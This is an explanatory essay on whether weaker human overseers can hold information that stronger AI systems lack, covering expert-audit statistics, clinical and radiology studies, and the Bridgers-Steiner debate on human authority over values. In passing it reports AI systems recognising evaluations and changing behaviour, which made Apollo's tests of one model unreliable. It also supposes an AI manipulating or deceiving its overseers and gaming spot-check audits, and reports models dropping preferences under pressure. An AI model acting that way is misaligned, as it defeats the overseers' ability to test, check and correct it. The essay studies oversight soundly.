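# What Weaker Human Overseers Know That Stronger AI Systems Do Not

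## How a weaker overseer can know more than a stronger AI

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people judge, correct or approve what an AI system does. It is simplest when the person checking the work understands it at least as well as the system that produced it. For a growing range of tasks, people no longer understand the work that well, and Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that people find it increasingly hard to verify what AI systems produce. But an overseer (the person or weaker system that does the checking) can be worse than an AI system at nearly everything and still know something about the case at hand that the system does not.

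When a patient arrives at an emergency department with bleeding in the stomach or gut, a doctor has to decide whether to admit them. Doctors have a formula for this, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which turns nine items about the patient into a risk score. Two patients with the same nine values get the same score, and any other formula that uses only those items would also score them equally, because a function always gives the same output for the same input. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) bases its account of human expertise on this observation. The doctor has examined both patients. If one looks far sicker than the other, the doctor has a reason to treat them differently that no formula could derive from the nine items.

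### Information and capability

Capability here means how well a person or system reasons from the information it has. An information advantage is knowledge of a relevant fact that the other party cannot work out from what it has observed, however capable it is. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*. In their simple model, a party makes a decision by processing the information it receives, so two parties can differ in their information or in how they process it. In one of their experiments, an AI model estimated house prices from a table of figures, while the people working with it also saw a photograph of the house. A larger model might process the table better, but it would still not have the photograph.

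Saying that an AI system lacks information "however capable it is" is a strong claim, because many facts that the system never observes directly leave traces in what it does observe. For example, a low price at a house's last sale may indicate a rotting porch even if the system has no photograph of it. A system good enough to pick up such traces will make up for some of the information it seemed to lack. Alur and colleagues note that an expert who beats a given family of models may have facts that are missing from the data, or may simply be using a rule that no model in the family can express. A better model could remove the expert's advantage only in the second case. Statistical tests can help to distinguish the two cases, and in the emergency room they gave strong evidence that doctors were adding information that the data lacked.

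### Four kinds of advantage

Machine-learning researchers use the term "unobservables" for features that influence an outcome but are unavailable to the model. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) point out in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* that the person using the model can often see some of them. People learn such facts in at least four ways, and some of the resulting advantages will be much easier to lose than others.

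The most familiar way is by being physically present and able to sense what the AI can't. A teacher can see a pupil slumped over the desk even when the software indicates that the pupil is making good progress. Holstein and colleagues describe fieldwork in which teachers routinely checked an AI system's recommendations against what they saw and heard in the classroom, and sometimes concluded that a recommendation had nothing to do with the real situation.

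A weaker overseer may also have local context, meaning knowledge of a particular place and its history. Suppose a scheduling program proposes sending deliveries to the side entrance of an office, which is closer to the storeroom. The caretaker knows that the house rule forbids this because the ramp floods. Someone could write that reason down, but nobody has. Local context may therefore be the easiest kind of advantage for an AI system to overcome, at least where people are willing to write it down.

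Tacit knowledge, which people show in skilled action or judgment but cannot fully put into words, is harder to hand over. A baker, for example, can feel when dough is ready. Holstein and colleagues suggest that models lack many human perceptions because people struggle to capture them as structured data. The baker can still demonstrate the skill, though, and a system could learn from a long enough record of demonstrations.

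The last way is through privileged access, which means being able to know something that others can only infer. One's own wishes are the standard example. A diner knows whether she wants the soup, while a waiter who has served her for ten years can only make a good guess. Privileged access doesn't make her infallible, since she may be wrong about whether she will enjoy it. Overseers can also have privileged access to facts about an AI system's situation. A manager who schedules a fire drill knows that it is a drill, while the staff have to work it out. People who test AI systems are in the manager's position, but this advantage is shrinking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international meeting of scientists, reports that some leading systems can recognise a test and change their behaviour accordingly. When the evaluation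 group Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6, the model mentioned the possibility of being under evaluation so often that Apollo concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of alignment.

### Meehl's broken leg

The classic discussion of private facts and formulas is in psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compares the forecasts of trained clinicians with those of simple statistical formulas. Meehl imagined a sociologist with an equation that predicts whether people will go to the cinema on a given night. The equation gives Professor X a .84 probability of going on Friday. The sociologist then learns that Professor X broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. The sociologist should obviously ignore the equation. It may be the best available guide to cinema-going in general, but anyone who has seen the cast can make a better prediction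 about Professor X.

Clinicians liked this example more than Meehl wanted them to, since his book was mainly a record of how badly they did. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes a tally of 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one counts, in which the formula was about equal or superior to the clinician in all but one. In one of the studies, 14 counsellors forecast the first-year grades of 543 college students. Their average error was larger than the formula's, even though they had both of its inputs, several further test results and a fresh interview of up to an hour with each student. Counsellors who knew the formula's prediction before making their own also tended to do worse than the formula, though that result was only borderline significant.

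In 1996, Grove and Meehl used this record to argue that people see "broken legs", exceptions that justify overruling a formula, too often. When the clinician and the formula agree, they are equally accurate. If clinicians were usually right when they overruled the formula, they would be more accurate overall. The studies show that they are not, so overruling does harm. People keep doing it because they remember the mistakes they corrected and forget the ones they introduced.

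The arithmetic shows only that clinicians' departures from the formula do not improve accuracy overall. As Grove and Meehl note, many departures have nothing to do with a special fact. The clinician may be weighing the same evidence badly, or inconsistently from one day to the next, and a few sound overrides could go unnoticed among these. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the sound overrides from the other departures. They advised clinicians to override the formula occasionally, on clear-cut facts, and to set a high threshold for doing so.

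In the original case, anyone can verify the hip cast by looking at it, and everyone agrees on how it affects a person's mobility. Ordinary judgments lack both features. For example, a parole board that overrules a formula because a prisoner seems remorseful can't reliably judge remorse or use it to predict reoffending.

### What the advantage is worth

The pair's accuracy depends heavily on how readily the overseer overrides the AI. Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right, while the overseer, working alone, gets 600 right. In 20 of the cases the AI gets wrong, she knows a fact that settles the answer. If she overrides the AI only in those 20 cases, the pair gets 920 right, or 92%. If she overrides it whenever they disagree, the final answer is always hers, so the pair scores 60%.

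Most real overseers will fall somewhere between these policies. Suppose the 20 cases are the only ones that she gets right and the AI gets wrong. Since the AI's total is 300 higher than hers, it must be right in 320 cases that she gets wrong. She therefore disagrees with it 340 times and is right in one disagreement out of 17. Now suppose she overrides it only in the 60 cases where she thinks she knows something special. If she is right in 20 of these and the AI is right in the other 40, the pair scores 880, which is worse than the AI's score alone. Twenty false alarms are enough to cancel the whole benefit, so her knowledge helps only if she can tell which cases it applies to.

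The complementarity region is the share of cases that the AI gets wrong and the person gets right, which is 2% in this example. Routing means deciding, case by case, whose answer to use. Compared with using the AI alone, routing can raise accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, and perfect routing achieves this.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves the general result behind the example. If the AI is the more accurate member of the pair, and the pair never rejects an answer on which both agree, then the pair does better than either member alone exactly when its overrides of the AI are right more often than wrong. The paper also examines seven clinical studies, and the pair beat both members in only three. In one of the other four, doctors assessed possible bleeding in short endoscopy videos with help from a simulated AI. They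 kept their own answer when the AI disagreed 1,059 times, and were right 410 times and wrong 649 times. The AI alone was right 83% of the time, the doctors alone 73%, and the doctors with the AI 78%.

In all three successes among these seven studies, the clinicians were already slightly more accurate than the AI, and in all four failures they were less accurate. This pattern is discouraging because a weaker overseer is, by assumption, in the same position as the clinicians in the failures. But the clinicians were reading scans, heart traces and video clips, so they had little information that an AI could not also have had. The studies are therefore better evidence about differences in capability than about private facts.

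To find their own advantage, people also need to know what information the AI uses, and they are often unsure. Staff who screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline told interviewers that they did not know which information their model used. Holstein and colleagues tested a remedy in an experiment in which 664 people predicted house prices with a model's help. Some participants saw prompts about the features that the model lacked. People with the model beat the model alone in every condition, so the additional features were useful. The prompts changed how people combined the model's estimate with their own judgment, but they did not improve accuracy.

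### Scalable oversight and complementarity

Scalable oversight, which some researchers call amplified oversight, is the search for ways a weaker overseer can reliably supervise a more capable AI system. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces two definitions of the term. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues used it for the problem of training an AI system well with limited human attention. By 2022 the emphasis had moved to ability, and Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) concerns systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. In its small experiment, people answered difficult exam and reading-comprehension questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant, and did substantially better than the assistant did alone or than they did without it. Other proposals have AI systems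 debate each other before a judge or, as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes, break a hard judgment into smaller ones that people can manage. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. Most of these methods try to compensate for what the overseer cannot do, whereas an information advantage would be something the overseer already has.

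Complementarity means that a person and an AI system together do better than either alone. Beating the unaided person is not enough. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which combinations of people and AI outperformed unaided people on average but did significantly worse than the better of the two parties. Even if both parties are accurate, they cannot correct each other when they make the same mistakes. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on how their errors must overlap, and finds that current models do not naturally meet them on real forecasting questions. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless proposes complementarity as a goal for oversight research, and some former Google DeepMind researchers have founded a nonprofit, Sampura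 Research, with an initial grant of $11 million to build better judges of AI output by combining people with AI.

### Four views and four questions

Opinions on this fall roughly into four camps. One camp holds that some human information is irreplaceable, because even a more sophisticated algorithm won't supply a fact that is missing from everything it receives, so someone who knows that fact must stay involved.

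Another view is that people have special standing on what they want. Bridgers, in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a discussion of the blog post on the same theme, considers an AI system that drafts a constitution, a written statement of the values it should follow. She argues that however intelligent the system becomes, the people whose values the constitution is meant to express have to decide whether it does. Although a sensor could in principle replace a nurse's eyes, it is much less clear what could replace her say over her own wishes.

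Those who expect AI to acquire what it lacks think the first camp has mistaken a temporary limit for a permanent one. The emergency-room formula has nine inputs because someone chose that number, and it could be given more. Grove and Meehl made a version of this point in 1996, when they noted that a formula can include as an input a nurse's remark that a patient seems "withdrawn". Giving an AI cameras, microphones and access to an organisation's messages shortens the list of things that only people know.

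The fourth view is that people do have private facts, but these don't reach the final decision because people override the AI too freely, defer to it too readily, or, as experiments with radiologists suggest, handle its advice badly once they have seen it. This is compatible with the first view, since people can waste information even when it is irreplaceable.

Four questions divide these camps. The most basic is how often people catch what AI misses when the task is oversight. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, see complementarity as a promising route to robust oversight, but consider it an open question whether it can be achieved on realistic tasks. If people almost never catch what AI misses, the first camp's principle could still hold, but it would apply to very few cases.

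An overseer's knowledge of her own wishes is of little use if the AI system has more reason to act without asking than to defer to her. Theorists study when a system has reason to defer to a person who knows something it does not, using assistance games. These are mathematical models in which a person and an AI system share one goal but have different information about it or about the world.

Another question is whether an overseer can keep an observation that the AI does not foresee. The obvious candidate is a held-out sensor, a source of observations that the overseer uses to check the AI and keeps out of its training and inputs. People who expect AI to acquire every sense and all context have to say whether it would also acquire this source when someone is trying to prevent it.

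Specialists with narrow knowledge may together be able to check broad work. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers tasks where no single expert can verify the whole answer. A cardiologist looking at a puzzling diagnosis, for example, may be able to say only that the trouble is not in the heart. This is a complementary label, which marks one answer as wrong without indicating which is right. Whether enough of these labels, from enough specialists, add up to a check on the whole answer depends partly on the mathematics and partly on how many specialists one can afford.

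## The view that people hold information no algorithm can recover

The case that people hold irreplaceable information is older than machine learning. It draws on an economist's argument against central planning and a chemist's account of skill, and since 2023 researchers have also had a statistical test for it. Almost as a matter of logic, capability cannot replace a missing fact. The strongest form of the view also makes an empirical claim, which needs evidence, that some facts will never reach any algorithm because people don't write them down or couldn't if they tried.

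### Knowledge of time and place

In the 1940s, economists disagreed about whether a central authority could run an economy as well as a market could. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that nobody ever has complete information about everyone's preferences and the available resources, because it exists only as scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces in the heads of separate people. In his view, the planners had misunderstood the problem by assuming they would have this information and would only need to calculate the best use of the resources.

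Hayek conceded that a panel of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he argued that it would lack "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". In his examples, one person knows of a machine that stands idle half the week, a shipper makes a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty, and an estate agent knows about opportunities that will be gone in a few days. In Hayek's view, almost everyone has some advantage of this kind over everyone else, and others can benefit from it only by leaving the decision to that person or by making it with their active cooperation.

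Hayek thought these people could not simply report what they know to a central authority, partly because such an authority works from statistics. Statisticians lump together items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be what matters for a given decision. He also thought the reports would come too late. Managers keep costs down by constantly making small adjustments to circumstances that nobody knew about the day before, and a central board could not collect and integrate all this knowledge in time to use it.

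Hayek's point about statistics is weaker today than his point about time. A planning board in 1945 had to work from tables of figures, whereas a current AI system can read the shipper's emails and examine a photograph of the idle machine. Rapid change is a harder problem, because even a system that reads everything can't learn of a change until somebody records it. But none of Hayek's examples is hard to put into words. The estate agent could easily list every opportunity she knows of, though she has little reason to, because she earns her living from knowing what others don't. Hayek therefore gives good reasons to expect that much useful knowledge will be unrecorded when someone has to make a decision, but he doesn't show that it can't be recorded.

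Hayek also thought that the "man on the spot" needs to know how his decision fits into the wider economy, as well as the local facts, and that prices supply this information in a very compressed form. If tin becomes scarce, the people who use it need to know only that it now costs more. They can economise without learning whether a mine has closed or a new use for tin has appeared. Similarly, an overseer with local knowledge will often need some of the AI system's broader information before she can use her own.

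### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". He had already set out the idea in detail in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), where he points out that a cyclist can keep her balance without being able to say how, and may even have a completely wrong theory of how she does it. He explains this by distinguishing what we attend to from what we rely on. The cyclist attends to riding and relies on many small muscular movements. If she turned her full attention to the movements, she would fall off.

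Polanyi thought recognition works the same way. Any description we can give of a friend's face would fit millions of other people, yet we can pick the friend out at a glance. British police at the time had a file of 550 facial features from which witnesses could assemble a likeness, but the likeness was still only one clue among others. Medical students likewise have to learn at the bedside what they cannot learn from a textbook's list of symptoms.

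He also cites experiments in which psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants soon began to anticipate the shocks, but they named the wrong syllables when asked which ones came before a shock. So people can know something without being able to report the basis for it. In this case, however, the experimenters knew the basis, because they had chosen the syllables.

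Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell is weak support for the view that they hold information no algorithm can recover, because it concerns only what people can put into words. He allowed that researchers might discover how cyclists balance, and he agreed that teachers pass on skills they cannot define, because the pupil works out the rest from examples. Machine learning also relies on examples. Software now recognises faces after training on labelled photographs, though nobody listed the features that distinguish one face from another.

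Some tacit knowledge may be harder to record. The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what makes it hard to state explicitly. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do but we can't describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and Kiesling (2010), in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, quotes Collins's example of riding the bicycle in traffic. A rider has to know what local drivers expect of cyclists, which differs from city to city and changes over time.

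Most of Hayek's examples are relational on this scheme, and so is the caretaker's knowledge that the ramp floods. For somatic knowledge, the obstacle may be the human body, since people react too slowly to ride a bicycle by following a formula for balance, but a robot with faster reactions might manage it. Collins considers collective knowledge the only real mystery left. The irreplaceability view is most likely to hold for this kind, because people acquire it by living among others. But driverless taxis now drive in traffic in several cities, so machines can evidently acquire some of it.

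### Auditing an expert

None of this shows whether a particular expert in a particular job knows anything useful that the data lack. Comparing her accuracy with an algorithm's won't show this either, as *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates with an invented example.

Suppose an outcome is the sum of a recorded quantity X, an unrecorded quantity U and random noise. X ranges from −2 to 2, and U from −1 to 1. An algorithm that receives only X can do no better than predict X. An expert knows both quantities but counts each as +1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative, then adds the two. She is also inconsistent, which adds noise to her forecasts. In simulations, the mean squared error (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome) was 1.33 for the algorithm and 2.67 for the expert. The best possible rescaling of her forecasts reduced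 her error only to 1.92.

Her forecasts could improve the algorithm's, even though they are much less accurate and an employer who looked only at accuracy would replace her. They contain a little information about U, which the algorithm can't get from any other source. Since the algorithm has X, it could subtract her crude treatment of X from her forecast and add a quarter of the remainder to its own prediction. This would reduce its error to about 1.21.

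To detect such experts, Alur and colleagues use past cases for which they have the recorded features X, the expert's forecast Ŷ and the outcome Y. Their null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to refute, is that Y and Ŷ are independent given X. This means that among cases with the same recorded features, the expert's forecast carries no further information about what will happen. The test has five steps:

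1. Pair up cases whose recorded features are identical, or as close to identical as possible.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two forecasts and leave everything else in place.
3. Compute the total error, or loss, of the forecasts in this reshuffled dataset.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, for example 1,000.
5. Count the share of reshuffled datasets in which the loss is as low as in the real one, or lower, breaking ties at random. This share is, to a close approximation, the p-value: the probability that an expert with no private information would have done this well by luck.

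If the null hypothesis is true and the two cases in each pair are identical in X, each forecast could just as easily have gone to the other case, so the real dataset should look like one more reshuffle. If it instead has a lower loss than almost all the reshuffled datasets, the expert must have been using something outside X to tell the paired cases apart. The test does not require a model of how she thinks or an algorithm to compare her with. In the invented example, with 1,000 cases and 100 pairs, the test detected her private information in 94% of runs.

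### Doctors and the bleeding score

Alur and colleagues then applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. They used the nine items in the Glasgow-Blatchford Score as the recorded features and the doctor's decision to admit or discharge as the forecast. They counted an outcome as bad if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

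By this measure the doctors were not very accurate. Only 55% of their decisions were right, whereas admitting every patient with a score above 2 would have been right 66% of the time. They erred toward caution, admitting 86% of patients although only about 42% had a bad outcome. They admitted 99% of the patients who went on to have a bad outcome, compared with 97% under the rule.

The researchers could form 1,000 pairs of patients who matched exactly on all nine items. In 956 of these pairs a swap changes nothing, because the two patients had the same outcome or received the same decision. In each of the other 44, one patient had a bad outcome and the other did not, and doctors admitted one and sent the other home. They admitted the right one in 42 pairs out of 44. If doctors had no information beyond the nine items, each of these pairs would be a coin toss, and the chance of getting at least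 42 right would be less than one in ten billion. (With 1,000 reshuffles the test cannot return a p-value below about 0.001, so the paper reports it as less than that.)

The extra information may have included whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more dangerous. The score does not account for them, and a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have no record of taking them, but a doctor can ask the patient.

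The doctors could also have been using numbers that were already in the hospital's computers. The score sorts measurements such as blood pressure into broad bands, so two "identical" patients may have had quite different readings. When the researchers repeated the test with the exact measurements, doctors were right in 36 of the 42 pairs that mattered. The bands are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, although none of the patients in that version matched exactly.

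A more serious worry is that the decision to admit may affect the outcome. Urgent treatment counts as a bad outcome, and patients can receive it only in hospital. Some patients who went home may have recovered without a treatment that a specialist would have given them on the ward, which would make the doctors look more perceptive than they were. The problem is smaller, but still present, because specialists, not the emergency doctors, decided on treatment at these hospitals, and the researchers could see when patients returned to the same hospital system.

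The test can also produce false positives when there are many features and few cases. Paired cases then differ in their recorded features, and an expert who responds to those differences appears to have private information. In one simulation with 500 cases, three features and an expert who had no private information, pairing every case produced a false positive in every run. The test can miss real private information too. When the recorded features did not predict the outcome, an expert had to be right about 75% of the time for the test to detect her private information reliably with 200 cases, and about 60% of the time with 1,200.

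### Cases that every model treats alike

No two chest X-rays are identical, so a test that requires identical cases can't be used on them. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) instead use cases that every model in a chosen class treats alike, which they call algorithmically indistinguishable. Formally, a group of cases S is indistinguishable if, for every model f in the class, the covariance between the model's prediction f(X) and the outcome Y within S is no larger than a small number α. Once we know that a case belongs to the group, the models' predictions add little information about its outcome.

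The method divides the cases into such groups, checks whether human forecasts still track outcomes inside each one, and uses the forecasts only where they do. Alur and colleagues prove that this reduces squared error, compared with any model in the class, by at least four times the squared covariance between forecast and outcome, minus 2α. For example, suppose half the patients in a group are ill and no model can distinguish them from the rest. The best available prediction is 0.5 for everyone, with a squared error of 0.25. If a doctor who calls half of them ill is right 70% of the time, the covariance is 0.1 and the error falls to 0.21.

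Their main experiment used eight leading models for reading chest X-rays, trained on 224,316 images. On 500 new images, the models and three radiologists were about equally good at detecting atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. But in 148 of the images, or 29.6%, all eight models diagnosed atelectasis. The models therefore could not tell which patients in this group had the condition, but the radiologists could to some extent. The three radiologists correctly ruled out atelectasis in 42.9%, 47.6% and 19.0% of the patients in the group who did not have it, while the models ruled it out in none. The results for two other conditions were similar for at least two of the three radiologists.

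For this 30% of patients, the radiologists were at best barely more accurate than the models, because they also cleared some patients who did have a collapsed lung. The published rates imply that the group contained 106 real collapses and 42 false alarms, so the models, which answered "collapsed" every time, were right in 106 cases. The three radiologists were right in 107, 97 and 107, so handing the whole group to one of them would have gained one correct answer at best and lost nine at worst. Their judgments still contained some information. When the first radiologist flagged an image, the lung had collapsed 79% of the time, compared with 49% when that radiologist cleared one. That difference is useful for deciding whom to examine again, but it hardly ever justifies overruling the models.

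The radiologists in this experiment saw only the X-ray, so whatever they noticed was in the image, and eight models had failed to extract it. Alur and colleagues reasonably treat the result as a lower bound on what radiologists can add, since in a hospital they might also see the patient. But the result is weak evidence that people hold information no algorithm can recover, because a better model could find the same signal. The answers counted as correct also came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, so some of the apparent human insight may be habits that radiologists share.

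A second experiment in the paper used photographs of groups who had just tried to solve an escape-room puzzle. People looked at the photographs and guessed which groups had succeeded, while the algorithm used 33 features of each picture, such as the number of people and whether they were smiling. The algorithm was right 72.2% of the time, and the best set of human guessers was right 67.3% of the time. Human guesses still contained extra information in every subset of photographs that simple decision trees could not divide further. People had more information than the algorithm in this experiment, but only because the algorithm received 33 numbers instead of the photograph itself.

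In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur and colleagues used this method to reanalyze the data on the bleeding patients. Exact matching on the nine items had split 2,893 patients into 669 groups, most of them far too small to show where doctors helped. They instead grouped patients whom simple decision trees could not tell apart, which left seven groups. Doctors' decisions still carried information within these groups, but adding them to the predictions made little difference. On 724 further patients, mean squared error was 0.1362 with the doctors' judgment and 0.1442 without it, a gap that was not statistically significant.

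The information was more useful for deciding which patients a doctor should judge. One policy sent one of the seven patient groups to doctors and automated the other 86% of decisions. It admitted 53.6% of the patients who turned out not to need admission, compared with 77.0% when doctors decided alone. But it also admitted only 97.4% of the patients who had a bad outcome, compared with the doctors' 99.7%, and fell short of the 99% minimum that clinical guidelines set for an automated rule. It can therefore be beyond reasonable doubt that doctors have private information, even if that information is worth little on average and most of its value is in a small share of cases.

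### What a positive result rules out

When the pairs match exactly and the forecast has not affected the outcome, a positive audit shows that no algorithm using only the recorded features can recover the expert's information, including algorithms nobody has invented yet. This is much stronger than showing that the expert beat one particular model, but it does not apply to algorithms with other inputs. When the researchers reran the invented example with X and U and counted U among the recorded features, the test indicated private information in only 3% of runs, about the expected rate of false alarms. The expert was making the same kind of forecast as before, but her advantage had depended entirely on U being unrecorded.

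The same is true of the real experiments. Someone could add blood thinners to the score as a tenth item, or give the escape-room algorithm the photograph, and the X-ray models may need only better training. Showing that no algorithm could ever recover what an expert knows would take an argument for why the missing fact must stay missing. Hayek's best argument of this kind is that the fact is too new for anyone to have recorded it, and Collins's is that only members of a society can acquire it. Both obstacles are serious, but how long they last depends on what AI systems can sense and take part in, which is where people who expect AI to acquire the missing data disagree.

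The view is easier to defend when it is limited to a particular decision at a particular time. People may know things that no amount of reasoning over a system's current inputs would reveal, and an audit can show that they do. The result applies only to those inputs, so an organisation that relies on human information would have to repeat the audit each time it gives the system a new source of data.

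This method is harder to apply to the oversight of AI systems. The pairing test does not work well with many features, and an AI system that reads thousands of pages before acting will never meet the same inputs twice. Alur and colleagues point to an alternative, matching cases on a model's prediction instead of its inputs. An auditor could pair answers to which the AI gave the same probability of being right, and check whether the overseer can tell the good ones from the bad. A positive result would show only that the overseer adds something to this system's own estimate, whether through private facts or better reasoning, but that is still useful to know for oversight. The auditor would still need many comparable cases and a reliable way to find out later which answers were right. Both are available for bleeding patients, but an auditor may have neither for a long research project that an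 AI system carries out once.

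## The view that people are the authority on what they want

In the emergency-room audit, researchers could score the doctors against what later happened to each patient. They would have no such record for checking what people want. If a guest says she would like the window seat, nobody can look up whether she is right. Human values are therefore a natural place to look for an advantage that people would keep no matter how capable AI becomes.

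### Accurate by definition

In their post on complementarity, Bridgers and colleagues wrote that people are "definitionally more accurate" than any AI in a set of cases defined by human values. They expected AI systems to become quite good at predicting how an AI should behave in unfamiliar situations, but thought it unlikely that AI could work out what people want in completely new situations without consulting them, partly because human values keep changing.

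Charlie Steiner, who writes on AI alignment, disagreed in the comments. He thought the assumption that people are always accurate about their values was convenient for easy problems but failed on hard ones. People give different answers in different contexts, and someone may disagree with her own answer when asked about it. She may even say that some other process, possibly an AI, would answer better. If the assumption were true, she would have to be right both when she gave the answer and when she disagreed with it.

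Bridgers, replying for her co-authors, distinguished two kinds of accuracy. Empirical accuracy is how well a particular group of people, with a given amount of time, expertise and incentive, can state their values and work out what these imply. She agreed that people can do this badly. Definitional accuracy concerns what makes something a human value at all. People have to hold it, and if nobody would endorse an AI's action even under the best conditions, the action is not in line with human values. She conceded that "accuracy" was a misleading word, and suggested saying instead that people are by definition the source of information about human values, even when that information is hard to elicit. Steiner accepted that.

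The revised claim is much harder to deny than the original, but it rules out much less. It excludes only actions that nobody would endorse, and among eight billion people almost any action has a supporter. An overseer would still need to know whose endorsement counts and how much agreement is enough. The claim also refers to the best conditions, and real overseers are short of time and information. What an overseer says is therefore only evidence of what she would endorse under better conditions, and an AI might in principle interpret that evidence better than she does.

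### A committee that nobody convenes

Bridgers wanted to improve the evidence by selecting and training people carefully, having them deliberate, and using AI to counter their biases. Steiner thought this was doomed as a main plan because people aren't very consistent, even in settings we would consider neutral, and their conclusions can depend on what they happened to read beforehand. Some may also regard their snap judgments as an important part of being human rather than errors to train away. He would prefer that AI learn a notion of human values that holds up despite people's inconsistency and disagreement.

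He also questioned whether people would need to meet at all. A committee that reviews an AI's proposal is a physical system, so a good enough predictor can foresee its verdict. Before each important decision, the AI could predict what the committee would say and use that as feedback. If the prediction is accurate, holding the meeting adds nothing, and Steiner thought it might even do harm, since an AI has more opportunity to manipulate real people than to manipulate a prediction built into its own decision-making.

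In their last reply, Bridgers, Jain, Greig and Shah asked how anyone would know that the predictions were accurate. They argued that people would have to evaluate what the AI had learned. If it did well, people could contribute less, but they would still need to check for changes in human values and in the system. They also noted that an AI could predict human values perfectly and still deceive its overseers. They were reluctant to assume that the AI knows best when people disagree with it.

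This reply doesn't refute Steiner, whose conclusion assumes accurate predictions, but it does show that somebody has to check their accuracy. The obvious way is to convene the committee for a sample of proposals. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 proposals and puts a random 50 to a real committee. If the AI predicted all 50 verdicts correctly, the organisation can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 6%. Relying on the AI for the rest would save 950 meetings but could still lead to dozens of wrong decisions, and the estimate is worthless if the AI can tell which proposals people will check.

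As Steiner's own point about framing suggests, the committee's verdict may depend on who sits on it, what they have read and how the AI words the proposal. Even if a predictor could perfectly foresee the verdict of every possible version of the committee, its predictions would not settle which version has authority when some approve and others refuse. Steiner was aware of this difficulty, and wrote that someone would first have to turn moral questions into questions about human behaviour in a philosophically satisfying way.

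AI may well turn out to be best at predicting what people will say. But the two sides still dispute what makes a verdict correct, and better prediction alone cannot resolve that.

### Privileged access and its limits

Philosophers have defended stronger and weaker versions of the claim that people have privileged access to their own minds. The strongest, often associated with Descartes, holds that nobody can be mistaken about her own present thoughts and feelings. A more modest version holds that she has a way of finding out about them that others lack, and that this usually makes her more reliable than they are. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) compares this way of finding out to hearing a song in your head, as opposed to inferring that there is one because you notice yourself humming.

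The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published the classic evidence against such access in 1977. In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was of the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly all said it had not.

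A philosophy article, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), objects that the shoppers were wrong about what caused their decision, which we shouldn't expect introspection to reveal. The objection seems right about wishes, since a diner can know that she wants the soup without knowing that a smell from the kitchen made her want it. But the experiment still matters for oversight, because it suggests that whoever arranges the options can influence what people prefer without their noticing. An AI system arranges the options when it presents its own proposals for approval.

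People can also lose track of what they chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately in 46 of 354 trials (13%). Including swaps they reported later, they detected at most 26%. Some participants cited features that only the rejected face had as reasons for their choice.

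The effect, which psychologists call choice blindness, also appears outside that laboratory. A Singaporean experiment, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found an immediate detection rate of 16.9%. Participants' preferences also shifted towards the faces they had supposedly chosen, but the shift did not last for days or weeks. *Choice Blindness* (2006), a Lund University dissertation, reports that supermarket shoppers who tasted jams and teas detected no more than a third of the swaps.

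Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on the kind of judgment that AI developers use in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of AI responses, and developers train the system to produce responses like the preferred ones. Wu had 50 people make such comparisons. In 200 trials, Wu showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and asked them to justify the choice. They noticed the swap in 9% of these trials, and 39 of the 50 people missed every swap.

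Replacing people with AI judges would not obviously help. Wu also tested 15 language models. Most objected when he calmly told them they had chosen the other response, but when he pressed them to change their answers, the median model gave up its preference 91.4% of the time.

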